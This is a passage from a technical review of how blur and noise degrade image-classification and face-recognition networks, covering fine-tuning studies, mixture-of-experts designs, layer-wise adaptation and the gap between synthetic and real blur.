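The larger scale stayed worse after fine-tuning, which also lowered its accuracy on clean images by almost three points. Fine-tuning a separate network for each scale and averaging their outputs gave 91.1% on clean images and 87.1% at radius 8, slightly better than the single network at scale 256. Vasiljevic and colleagues doubted that the gain was worth storing two networks.

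The fine-tuning mixture mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning on radius 8 alone severely reduced accuracy on clean images, to below the 61.0% that the original network had managed at radius 8. The mismatch therefore does more damage when a network is trained on heavy blur and tested on clean images than the reverse. A likely reason is that training on heavy blur alone makes a network respond strongly to the faint detail that survives, so a clean image contains far more detail than the network's weights can handle.

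By contrast, training on a mixture of clean images and images blurred at radius 4 raised accuracy on clean images by half a point and also helped at radius 8. Matching the training set more closely to one expected blur brought a small gain on that blur but a larger loss on the kinds of image left out of training.

Blurred training images also help a much newer kind of model. *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025) fine-tuned InternVL2.5, an open multimodal model, to read the displays of digital measuring devices. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9% on a measure of how closely its answers match the correct text. The score rose to 88.9% after fine-tuning on 10,000 images without motion blur, and to 95.2% when about a fifth of the 10,000 images had motion blur of varying strength and direction.

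### Transfer from one kind of blur to another

Networks fine-tuned on defocus blur were less accurate than the original network on images with straight-line motion blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues found this for every combination of defocus disks in the training data, and the loss was severe when the data contained only disks of radius 8.

One possible explanation is that the kernels remove detail in different directions. A horizontal line kernel averages pixels along a row, so it blurs vertical edges, such as the legs of a table, but leaves horizontal ones, such as the edge of the tabletop, sharp. A disk kernel blurs edges equally in every direction.

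Training on clean and disk-blurred images therefore gives a network examples with fine detail in every direction and examples with fine detail in none. Motion blur differs from both because it leaves full detail in one direction and little in the other. This explanation fits the result, but testing it directly would require something like training on straight-line blur at some angles and testing at others.

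In *Impact of Image Blur on Classification and Augmentation of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Lébl, Šroubek and Flusser (2023) trained an 18-layer ResNet on each of four kinds of blur separately and tested it on all four. On 38 faces, with one photograph per person and kernels up to 125 pixels wide, the network scored above 99% whenever training and test blur matched. Training on motion blur gave 82.0% on Gaussian blur, while training on Gaussian blur gave only 55.7% on motion blur. This asymmetry disappeared when they repeated the test with five animal classes from ImageNet and smaller kernels, where the two figures were 68% and 70%.

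In the animal test, accuracy was between 70% and 74% when the blur types matched and between 58% and 70% when they did not; guessing would give 20%. Mismatched blur therefore still lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, but much less than in the face test. A network that has to tell apart 38 single pictures can memorise how each one looks under a particular blur kernel, but it cannot do this with hundreds of different cats.

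Lébl and colleagues also varied the size of the blur. With faces, the network coped with gaps of up to 25 pixels between the kernel widths in its training data, but only with blurs up to about 10 pixels wider than the largest training blur. With animals, it could hardly go beyond the largest training blur. They advise sampling sizes coarsely and always including the largest blur expected. Vasiljevic and colleagues' network extrapolated better, since training on radius-4 blur improved accuracy at radius 8, but including radius 8 in the training was safer.

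### Where the network becomes insensitive to blur

The fine-tuned network makes similar predictions for a clean photograph and its blurred copy, so its responses to the two must converge at some depth. To find where, Vasiljevic and colleagues compared the responses to both images at each of VGG-16's five pooling layers. At each position they recorded only whether each filter's response was positive or zero, then calculated the share of filters for which this differed between the two images.

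In both the original network and the one fine-tuned on radius 8 alone, the two versions of an example photograph produced different responses in all five layers. After training on the mixture, the responses became similar at the fifth pooling layer and, to a lesser extent, at the fourth, but those in the early layers still differed as much as before. The later layers had learned to produce similar responses from different inputs.

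Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that one reason is that early layers cover too little of the image at once to detect whether it is blurred. This is plausible because each output of VGG-16's first pooling layer depends on a patch only 6 pixels wide, while the radius-8 disk is almost 11 pixels across at scale 256. Within such a patch, a blurred edge looks much like a smooth shadow. Each output of the fifth pooling layer depends on a patch 212 pixels wide, which is most of the picture. At scale 512, where the disk is twice as wide, clear differences remained even in the fifth pooling layer, which is consistent with the lower accuracy at that scale. The measure ignores how strong each response is, so it is only approximate.

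### Removing the blur first

Instead of retraining the network, one can sharpen the photograph and give it to an ordinary network. This is simple in principle when the blur kernel is known, because blur multiplies the strength of each wave pattern in the image by a fixed factor, and dividing by that factor undoes it. But a disk-shaped kernel reduces some patterns to almost nothing. Dividing by such small factors also magnifies rounding errors, so software must fill in what it cannot recover.

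Vasiljevic and colleagues describe deblurring as difficult and computationally intensive, and they adapted the network instead. Their fine-tuned network received no information about the blur radius and needed no extra processing step.

In practice, deblurring software has to estimate the kernel or learn to work without it, and learned methods often fail on blur unlike what they trained on. *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022) trained a deblurring network on two standard collections, GoPro and REDS. On real blur, the network either left severe artefacts or failed to remove the blur. Training on a more realistic simulation improved the result by 0.47 decibels compared with training on GoPro and by 1.16 compared with REDS.

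### Outlining objects in blurred images

Fine-tuning restored a much smaller share of the lost accuracy in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. Vasiljevic and colleagues used Zoomout, a segmentation method built on VGG-16, on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs with hand-drawn outlines.

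| Zoomout | Clean | Radius 4 | Radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, original | 70.0% | 50.0% | 23.1% |
| Whole image, fine-tuned | 68.2% | 58.7% | 43.0% |
| Near boundaries, original | 55.5% | 33.5% | 13.2% |
| Near boundaries, fine-tuned | 54.2% | 44.2% | 30.5% |

At a blur radius of 8, fine-tuning restored only about two fifths of the lost score, compared with almost nine tenths in classification. The researchers attribute this to blur smearing the boundaries that the network has to find. That must be part of the reason, but fine-tuning recovered about the same share within four pixels of a boundary as over the whole image, so there may be other causes.

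The training data may also have limited the recovery. The original Zoomout network was trained on VOC and the larger COCO collection, but it was fine-tuned on the VOC training set alone. The smaller set of photographs could account for some of the 1.8 points lost on clean images as well. The table therefore does not show that 43.0% is the best score possible on images blurred at radius 8.

### Does synthetic blur stand in for real blur?

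All these results come from blur that software added to good photographs. Real defocus depends on distance, so a background can be soft while the object in front of it is sharp. Real motion blur can affect a running dog but not the sofa behind it. In a camera, blur also occurs before the sensor records the light, so an out-of-focus lamp spreads into a bright disk. Software produces a dimmer disk because it blurs a photograph in which the lamp's brightness was already clipped to the maximum pixel value.

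The disk is itself a simplification. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) computed the kernels of common lens faults, such as coma, which gives each point of light a tail. These kernels are often lopsided and differ between red, green and blue. They matched the kernels in size to the disk blur in ImageNet-C, tested 70 networks, and found that both accuracy and the ranking of the networks changed with the shape of the kernel. They concluded that disks are only weak proxies for real lens blur. In a sequel, *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (2025), they modelled the blur of 100 real lenses and again found that performance varied significantly from lens to lens.

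These are still simulations, and tests on real photographs are scarce. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) notes that public datasets with real defocus are rare for tasks such as segmentation, so it had to treat a segmentation model's output on the sharp version of each photograph as the correct answer.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". They trained a 50-layer ResNet in several ways and compared its errors on these photographs with its average error on four kinds of ImageNet-C blur. The training methods included AugMix, which blends simple random edits of each training image, and DeepAugment, which passes the images through an image-processing network whose workings are randomly disturbed.

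| Training of the ResNet | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
| First on a larger image collection | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that synthetic blur tracks real blur. They were responding to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which compared 204 ImageNet models and found little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic changes to natural ones. But the gains differ a lot in size. The best method cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur.

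Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a larger test. They used 8,900 photographs taken by blind people who wanted to know what was in front of them. Crowd workers had marked 2,528 of these photographs as blurred. Across 90 networks, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet-C's synthetic blurs was associated with only 0.42 extra points on the photographs with real blur. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that methods for improving robustness have become overfitted to synthetic degradations.

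The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. About a third of the gain on synthetic blur carried over to real blur in the Flickr test, and about two fifths in the other test. Synthetic blur seems good enough for predicting which of two networks will be more accurate on real blur, but not how much more accurate.

Part of the shortfall may come from the photographs. Müller and colleagues point out that blur in real pictures is usually milder than in ImageNet-C, which leaves less accuracy to regain. In Bafghi and Gurari's data, the networks' accuracy was about 32 points lower on flawless photographs than on ImageNet, and only about 6 points lower still on blurred photographs by the same group of photographers. Most of the difficulty therefore had nothing to do with blur, and a network that handled blur perfectly would still do badly. The Flickr collection has no sharp versions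 of its pictures, so it can't be used to measure how much accuracy was lost to blur.

Real blur can reduce accuracy much more when the answer depends on small print. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) asked four multimodal models to identify household products in photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. They counted an answer as correct only if it got details such as the brand and variety right.

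| Model | No quality problem (729 images) | Blur only (143 images) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 49.7% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 51.7% |

The two columns show different products. With 143 images, the standard error is three to four points, but losses of 17 to 36 points are far too large to be due to chance. When a photograph was both blurred and rotated, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 57.3%. The models often read the large brand name correctly but missed the flavour printed beneath it.

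Garg and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on sharp images and never learned to handle blur, the same explanation Vasiljevic and colleagues had given for VGG-16. Garg and colleagues did not test this by fine-tuning the models. Blur may also have erased some of the small print. The researchers kept only photographs with clear, checkable product labels, but a person may recognise a familiar box from its colours and layout without being able to read every word on it.

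## Fine-tuning on noise and on blur, separately and together (2017)

In 2017, groups in Singapore and Arizona fine-tuned networks on noise as well as blur. They wanted to know whether one network could handle both, and how much of it had to change.

### Fine-tuning only the first layers

Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared two ways of adapting a network to degraded images: retraining it from random weights, and fine-tuning only the first few layers of a pre-trained network. They expected fine-tuning the early layers to work because blur and noise alter edges, colours and textures, which those layers detect, but have little effect on what the image means.

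They first tried both methods on small images. They used LeNet-5, a network with four trainable layers, for the handwritten digits of MNIST. They used a network with five trainable layers for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes. The degradations were motion blur along a random path of up to 4 steps, defocus disks with a radius of up to 4 pixels, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 4 on the 0–255 scale. In a fourth condition, they applied all three to the same image.

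The noise σ and the blur radius both have a maximum of 4, but at that limit the blur is much more severe. A disk of radius 4 is about 9 pixels across, nearly a third of the width of an MNIST digit, whereas noise with σ = 4 is less than half as strong as the mildest noise in Dodge and Karam's 2016 study. This difference helps explain why noise barely raised the error on MNIST while defocus blur raised it a lot.

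Fine-tuning and full retraining both greatly reduced the error on degraded images. Fine-tuning only the first three layers worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them. At low severities it also matched full retraining, and on CIFAR-10 it took 90 minutes instead of 135. Full retraining was better at high severities. Freezing the later layers can't explain this gap, because fine-tuning every layer fell short by about the same amount. A more likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned for fewer passes and at 1% of the learning rate they used for retraining, so the weights could not change much.

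For ImageNet, the first three layers of AlexNet were fine-tuned on 50,000 training images, about 4% of the full set, to simulate a user with few labelled images. Every degraded image had all three degradations, each at a random severity.

| AlexNet | Top-1 error, clean | Top-1 error, degraded | Top-5 error, clean | Top-5 error, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 53.1% | 20.1% | 28.2% |
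| First three layers fine-tuned | 42.9% | 47.7% | 20.4% | 23.6% |

Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning recovered 5.4 of the 10.2 points of top-1 accuracy lost to the degradations, with no loss on clean images. Vasiljevic and colleagues recovered almost nine tenths of the top-5 accuracy lost to heavy blur, but they adapted all of VGG-16 and used the whole training set. Zhou and colleagues also used a tiny learning rate on ImageNet, at most 0.00000001. Their result is best read as a minimum for what fine-tuning can recover.

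### One network for noise and another for blur

In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) fine-tuned separate copies of VGG-16, the most resilient network in their earlier study, on Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. They chose these two distortions because noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it.

Dodge and Karam used four datasets: Caltech101 and Caltech256 (everyday objects), Scene67 (indoor scenes), and 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The Caltech sets had only 25 training images per class. For each dataset, they replaced the last layer of VGG-16 to fit the number of classes and trained the network on clean images. They then fine-tuned one copy of the network on noisy images and another on blurred images, each until its error on held-out images stopped falling.

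Half the images in each training batch stayed clean. The other half received noise with a random standard deviation from 0 to 100, or blur with a random severity from 0 to 10 pixels. The severity was redrawn each time an image came up, so the network rarely received the same version twice.

Dodge and Karam used a very wide range of blur. They blurred the images after cropping them to 224 pixels, so the blur did not shrink before it reached the network. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that VGG-16 already failed on most ImageNet photographs at a Gaussian blur equivalent to about 5.3 pixels in its input, and nearly half of Dodge and Karam's range exceeds that level.

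They summarised each accuracy curve by its AUC. These are the results for the 50 ImageNet classes:

| Training images | Noise AUC | Blur AUC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Clean and noisy | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Clean and blurred | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Clean, noisy and blurred | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Training on noise raised the noise AUC by 0.25 but the blur AUC by only 0.02. Training on blur raised the blur AUC by 0.39 and slightly lowered the noise AUC. The other three datasets show the same pattern. Across all four, training on one degradation raised the AUC for that degradation by 0.20 to 0.39 and changed the AUC for the other by between −0.03 and +0.05.

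One plausible explanation is that the two degradations call for opposite changes. A filter can reduce noise by averaging over neighbouring pixels, which cancels random errors but also weakens the fine detail left in a blurred image. Amplifying faint edges can compensate for blur, but it amplifies noise too. If so, training on either degradation should reduce accuracy on the other, though the clean images in every batch may have kept this effect small.

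The lack of transfer also appears in a vision transformer, a newer design. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned the model separately on three levels of Gaussian blur and three of Gaussian noise, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs each time. Training on the heaviest blur raised top-1 accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on heavy noise. Training on noise likewise hardly changed accuracy on heavy blur.

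An earlier experiment on small images had a different outcome. In *Image Quality Assessment Guided Deep Neural Networks Training*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on clean CIFAR-10 images plus images with either one type of degradation or all types. The table gives the network's top-1 accuracy at the strongest setting of each degradation.

| Training images | Clean | Blur (σ = 1.2 pixels) | Noise (σ ≈ 36) | JPEG (quality 4) |
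|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 79.4% | 43.6% | 39.2% | 39.1% |
| Clean and blurred | 78.1% | 75.1% | 58.5% | 46.9% |
| Clean and noisy | 79.4% | 52.6% | 74.9% | 49.6% |
| Clean and JPEG | 75.3% | 65.6% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| All of these | 76.7% | 72.1% | 72.5% | 59.9% |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on blur improved accuracy on noise by 19 points, and training on noise improved accuracy on blur by 9. Severity may explain part of the difference from Dodge and Karam's results. Dodge and Karam's strongest noise was about three times as strong as Chen and colleagues', so a benefit confined to mild noise would almost disappear in their AUC. Chen and colleagues also left out the usual random changes of brightness and contrast during training, so any extra variety in the images may have helped. Training on a degradation directly still always worked better than relying on transfer.

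### Can one network learn both?

Dodge and Karam's results give little support to their argument that a network can adapt to one type of degradation but not to several at once, which was the basis for their more elaborate system. On the ImageNet classes, the network trained on both noise and blur matched the noise-only network on noise and gained 0.35 on blur, compared with 0.39 for the blur-only network. Across both degradations and four datasets, joint training kept about 90% or more of the single-degradation network's gain in seven of eight comparisons. In the other, blur on Caltech256, it kept 75%.

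The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the joint network. A quarter of its training images were noisy and a quarter were blurred, while each specialist trained on a set in which half the images had a single type of degradation. The joint network therefore trained on half as many examples of each degradation per batch. Chen and colleagues reported similar results. Their jointly trained network stayed within about three points of the specialists at every severity and slightly beat the JPEG specialist on mild JPEG compression.

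Dodge and Karam also cited Zhou and colleagues, whose network trained on combined degradations had a much higher error than the average for networks trained on single ones. But Zhou and colleagues applied all the degradations to the same image, which made their combined test images harder to recognise than images with only blur or only noise. The higher error therefore does not show that joint training failed.

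The journal version, *Quality Robust Mixtures of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), makes the weaker claim that a single fine-tuned network has difficulty performing well across several types of degradation. In these experiments, fine-tuning was weak mainly on the degradation left out of the training data. Dodge and Karam could not tell how general that weakness was because they used only two degradations. Geirhos and colleagues took up the question in 2018 with a larger set of degradations.

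### The mixture of experts

Dodge and Karam's alternative was a mixture of experts, a design from 1991 in which several networks each specialise in part of a problem and another network weights their outputs. Their three experts were the copies of VGG-16 trained separately on clean, noisy and blurred images. All three receive the same photograph, and the system gets no information about how it was degraded.

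The first step is to find good weights for combining the experts. For each type and severity of degradation, Dodge and Karam ran the experts on validation images, because the experts had already fitted the training images too closely. They then looked for the three weights, adding up to one, that minimised the cross-entropy

−Σ ln(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the experts give to the correct class, and the sum runs over all the images with that degradation and severity.

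Dodge and Karam chose one set of weights per severity instead of one per image because the best weights for single images were hard to predict. They may have been hard to predict because the formula's minimum for a single image always gives full weight to whichever expert is most confident in the correct class, and that expert can change from one photograph to the next.

As an invented example, suppose five validation images have heavy noise. On four of them, the clean, noise and blur experts assign the correct class probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.15. On the fifth, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.05 and 0.20. Equal weights give an average cross-entropy of 1.26. Using the noise expert alone lowers it to 1.01, despite a large loss on the fifth image. The minimum is 0.92, with weights of about 0.17 on the clean expert, which reduces the loss when the noise expert is wrong, 0.83 on the noise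 expert and 0 on the blur expert.

The second step is to train a small gating network to predict these weights from a photograph. It has seven convolutional layers and about 98,500 parameters, compared with 135 million in each expert. Training minimises the squared difference between its output and the target weights, plus a small penalty that pulls the output towards equal weights.

When a new photograph arrives, the gating network estimates the weights and the system adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions. Suppose the photograph shows a bus under heavy noise and the gating network reproduces the weights from the example:

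| Class | Clean expert | Noise expert | Blur expert | Plain average | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Truck | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Tram | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

A plain average gives "tram" because the clean expert has high confidence in the wrong class, while the weighted sum gives "bus". In the real system, the best weights were fairly even at low severities, where all three experts are useful, and shifted towards the matching specialist as the degradation worsened.

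The mixture scored 0.78 on noise and 0.68 on blur for the ImageNet classes, slightly above both specialists. Dodge and Karam also tested a plain average of the experts and a "hard" version that uses only the expert with the largest weight. The table gives the average of the noise and blur AUCs.

| Dataset | Clean training | Joint training | Plain average | Hard mixture | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
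| Caltech101 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Caltech256 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Scene67 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Choosing the right expert added 0.01 to 0.03 to the result of joint training, and blending the experts added another 0.01 or 0.02. These gains are consistent but small next to the 0.17 to 0.30 that joint training had already added. Some of the benefit may come from having three networks, since combining several networks usually improves accuracy. A fairer comparison would have been with three jointly trained networks whose outputs were averaged, but Dodge and Karam did not test this. They also did not test images that were both noisy and blurred, which none of the experts had been trained on.

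The full mixture has 405 million weights. *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) criticises it as a complex ensemble that needs an additional identical network for each type of degradation.

### Sharing the late layers

Dodge and Karam had already tried to make the mixture smaller. In an existing design, the TreeNet, several networks share their early layers and then split into separate branches. Dodge and Karam reasoned that early layers might need to adapt differently to noise and blur, and that the late layers contain most of the weights. Their Inverted-TreeNet therefore gives each expert its own early layers and shares the late layers among all the experts.

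To train the system, they froze the late layers with the weights learned on clean images and fine-tuned only the early layers on each degradation. The system uses the gating network's weights to blend the experts' intermediate responses where the branches meet, so it runs the shared layers only once.

The table compares the two designs at different split points among VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers. Each value is the AUC averaged over noise, blur and three datasets (the two Caltech sets and Scene67). On the same measure, the clean network scores 0.30, joint training 0.53 and the full mixture 0.56.

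| Position of the split | AUC, early layers adapt | Weights (millions) | AUC, late layers adapt | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 convolutional layers | 0.39 | 135.0 | 0.56 | 404.4 |
| After 4 | 0.49 | 135.5 | 0.55 | 404.1 |
| After 7 | 0.55 | 138.4 | 0.55 | 401.2 |
| After 10 | 0.58 | 150.2 | 0.52 | 389.4 |
| After all 13 | 0.59 | 164.4 | 0.46 | 375.2 |

The best Inverted-TreeNet adapts all the convolutional layers and shares only the fully connected ones. It is more accurate than the full mixture and has about 40% as many weights. Dodge and Karam suggest that freezing the fully connected layers stops them from overfitting the degraded images. This is plausible, because those layers have about 120 million weights and the Caltech sets have only 25 training images per class.

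Dodge and Karam concluded that early layers are the more important ones to adapt, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Adapting only the first two convolutional layers works badly, probably because their filters cover patches a few pixels wide, too small to average out strong noise or to recognise heavy blur. When the network is split after the seventh layer, the two designs are equally accurate. Adapting the late layers can therefore also correct for the degradation, but it takes about 133 million weights per expert, compared with 1.7 million for the first seven layers.

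The best Inverted-TreeNet saves more in storage than in computing time, because it still runs three full sets of convolutional layers. VGG-16 performs about 15 billion multiplications per photograph in those layers and only about 0.12 billion in the fully connected ones. The hard mixture saves computing time instead, since it stores three networks but runs only one of them, plus the small gating network.

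Later work supports adapting early layers when training images are scarce. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned a 26-layer ResNet on small sets of degraded CIFAR-10 images. Changing only the first of its three blocks of layers gave almost 3% higher accuracy on average than changing every weight. The advantage shrank as they added training images. When they swapped the labels instead of degrading the images, changing the last layer worked best. They argue that fine-tuning should change the layers closest to whatever has changed in the data, and that changing the rest on a few examples erases useful things the network has learned.

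Changing every layer was riskier when the network was adapted without labels, using a method that adjusts the weights after each test image to make the network's predictions more confident. On degraded ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 49.0% when only the first block could change, but fell to 1.8% when every layer could.

### Early weights, late responses

Dodge and Karam varied which weights could change during fine-tuning. Vasiljevic and colleagues instead compared neurons' responses to sharp and blurred images, and found that fine-tuning on blur made only the late responses similar, leaving the early ones as different as before. The two results seem to conflict, but a neuron's response depends on the weights of every layer before it, so a change in early weights may have its clearest effect much later in the network.

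The Inverted-TreeNet practically requires its adapted early layers to produce nearly the same output for a blurred photograph as for a clean version of it. The shared layers that follow were trained on clean images and then fixed, so they could not otherwise classify the blurred photograph correctly. Responses within the early layers can differ in any way, as long as most of the difference is gone before the shared layers.

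The two studies also agree on the location in the network. Vasiljevic and colleagues found the most similar responses at the fifth pooling layer, which comes directly after the 13th convolutional layer, where Dodge and Karam's best split lies. They found weaker similarity at the fourth pooling layer, which comes after the tenth convolutional layer, where Dodge and Karam's second-best split lies. The match could be partly luck, since Vasiljevic and colleagues showed the responses for a single photograph and Dodge and Karam did not measure how similar the responses of their adapted layers were.

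Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect in their CIFAR-10 network. They measured how much edge strength varied across the responses of the last convolutional layer, a rough sign of how much detail they contain. Blur lowered this measure in the original network. Fine-tuning brought it back to about its level on clean images, while full retraining raised it above that level. The retrained network apparently learned its own representation of blurred images, since no fixed layers or earlier weights constrained it.

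For neurons in the 11th convolutional layer, Dodge and Karam computed the image that produces the strongest response. After fine-tuning, this image stayed nearly the same for some neurons and changed for others, and for a few the method could no longer find an image that activated them. Dodge and Karam took this as a sign that becoming robust may involve switching off some neurons. The images don't show which layers' weights changed, because a change in any of the first ten layers could have the same effect.

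Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, trained a simple classifier on the responses of each layer of a 50-layer ResNet and measured how much its accuracy dropped on degraded images. Three popular ways of making networks more robust reduced this drop in the deep layers but hardly changed it in the shallow ones. Yet freezing the shallow layers' weights early in training raised the whole network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting them to an earlier state partway through training raised it to 43.1%.

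Gao and colleagues' transformer fits this account only in part. Fine-tuning raised its confidence in the correct class mainly in the middle and late layers. But at the second-to-last layer, its responses to sharp and blurred copies of a photograph were no more alike than before. Gao and colleagues translated the responses into simpler features before comparing them, which may have hidden some changes. A network can also classify two images correctly while responding to them differently, as long as the differences do not affect the choice of class.

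### Quality scores and selected filters

Two other methods from this period changed how a network learns from degraded images without adding experts. Chen and colleagues wanted a network to be less confident about poor images. The training target is normally 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They replaced the 1 with a score for how closely the degraded image resembles the original, and divided the remainder equally among the other classes. With ten classes and a score of 0.7, each wrong class gets a target of about 0.03. In their jointly trained network, this raised accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 79.0%, nearly the level reached by training on clean images, but lowered accuracy under the strongest JPEG compression by 1.4 points.

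Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, applied partial fine-tuning to individual filters. They ranked the filters in each layer by how much their responses differed between clean and degraded images, then retrained only the top quarter. This worked better than retraining every filter in the same layers when there were few degraded training images and the degradation was moderate, but retraining every filter was better with many images or heavy degradation. At the mildest settings, including noise with σ = 5, there was almost no lost accuracy to recover.

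Blur and noise mostly affected the same filters in the first layer. The quarter of filters most affected by blur and the quarter most affected by noise had 6 of 8 filters in common in one network and 19 of 24 in another, while chance alone would give about 2 and 6. Bianchi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning on one degradation might therefore protect a network against the other, but left this for future work. Dodge and Karam's results make it doubtful, at least at high severities, and a filter vulnerable to both degradations can still need a different correction for each.

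## Degraded test sets for faces, traffic signs, objects and a commercial vision service

The studies described so far tested only laboratory networks, mostly on photographs of everyday objects and scenes. Between 2016 and 2018, other groups ran the same kind of test on faces and traffic signs, and on commercial vision services.

### Faces

In 2015, Karam and Zhu degraded photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, but they tested only how well people recognized them. *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* (Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues, 2016) used the same collection to test three networks. The system held one clean photograph of each of 4,249 people and had to identify the person in each of 3,143 other photographs. Each network turned every photograph into a list of numbers, and the system picked the person whose clean photograph had the most similar list.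 The study degraded only the photographs to be identified, so the test resembles comparing a frame from a street camera with good portraits on file.

Blur and noise reduced accuracy severely. At the strongest noise (σ = 50 for Gaussian noise), all three networks identified fewer than 6% of the people correctly, although Dodge and Karam's noise range for objects extended twice as far. Identifying one person among thousands requires finer distinctions than most ImageNet classes do, which may explain why moderate noise was enough to cause such a large drop. Halving or doubling the contrast reduced accuracy much less, and changes in colour balance hardly affected it. Brightening the photographs clearly lowered accuracy, while darkening them had surprisingly little effect.

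Karahan and colleagues also blacked out parts of the face. This changes what the image shows, so it isn't a degradation in the sense used here, but it provides a comparison for the noise result.

| Share of people named correctly | VGG-Face | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.1% | 51.8% | 77.1% |
| Mouth covered | 37.0% | 22.0% | 54.7% |
| Nose covered | 20.7% | 20.3% | 35.6% |
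| Dark glasses | 25.9% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| Eyes and eyebrows covered | 6.3% | 3.0% | 6.8% |

The strongest noise therefore reduced accuracy about as much as a black bar across the eyes and eyebrows. Karahan and colleagues write that people can still easily recognise the noisy faces, but they did not test human recognition.

Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, tested an easier task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Half of their 6,000 pairs did, so guessing would score 50%. They degraded one photograph in each pair over much wider ranges, with blur up to σ = 20 pixels and Gaussian noise up to σ = 200.

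Blur again lowered accuracy the most easily and consistently. Noise, overexposure and missing pixels also lowered it considerably. Overexposure destroys information because bright pixels are cut off at the maximum value. At the strongest setting, which multiplied brightness by nine, every value above 28 became 255. Contrast loss had a mild effect by comparison, and accuracy stayed above 90% with more than 60% of the contrast gone. JPEG compression barely affected accuracy until the lowest quality, where each block of 8 × 8 pixels becomes a single flat colour. Even then, accuracy was about the same as under a blur of σ = 5.

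These accuracies may be higher than a system would achieve in daily use. The test protocol sets the similarity score required for a match separately for each tenth of the data, presumably using pairs with the same degradation. A working system uses one fixed threshold, and because noise lowers the scores, it would start rejecting true matches long before the network lost the ability to tell people apart. In one example from Karahan and colleagues, VGG-Face's similarity score for two photographs of the same person fell from 0.79 to 0.22 as noise rose to σ = 50.

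Among the degradations the studies share, blur and noise harm face recognition most, and JPEG compression and contrast loss have mild effects, as Dodge and Karam had found for object recognition. The networks rank differently, however. GoogLeNet had resisted noise better than the shallower networks on ImageNet, but in Grm and colleagues' test it lost accuracy fastest under both blur and noise. Grm and colleagues used a later version of GoogLeNet and trained all four networks from scratch on the same 1.8 million faces, so different training data cannot explain its weakness.

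Later tests suggest that the ranking of degradations by harm also depends on the task and the training data. *OODFace* (2024) tested 19 newer face models and found that defocus blur caused negligible losses for most of them, possibly because their training photographs already included some blur. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to 66,662 photographs and sent them to services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which only had to find the faces. Noise, weather and zoom blur (a smear outwards from the centre) did the most harm, whereas blur and digital corruptions were hardest for ImageNet networks.

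### Traffic signs

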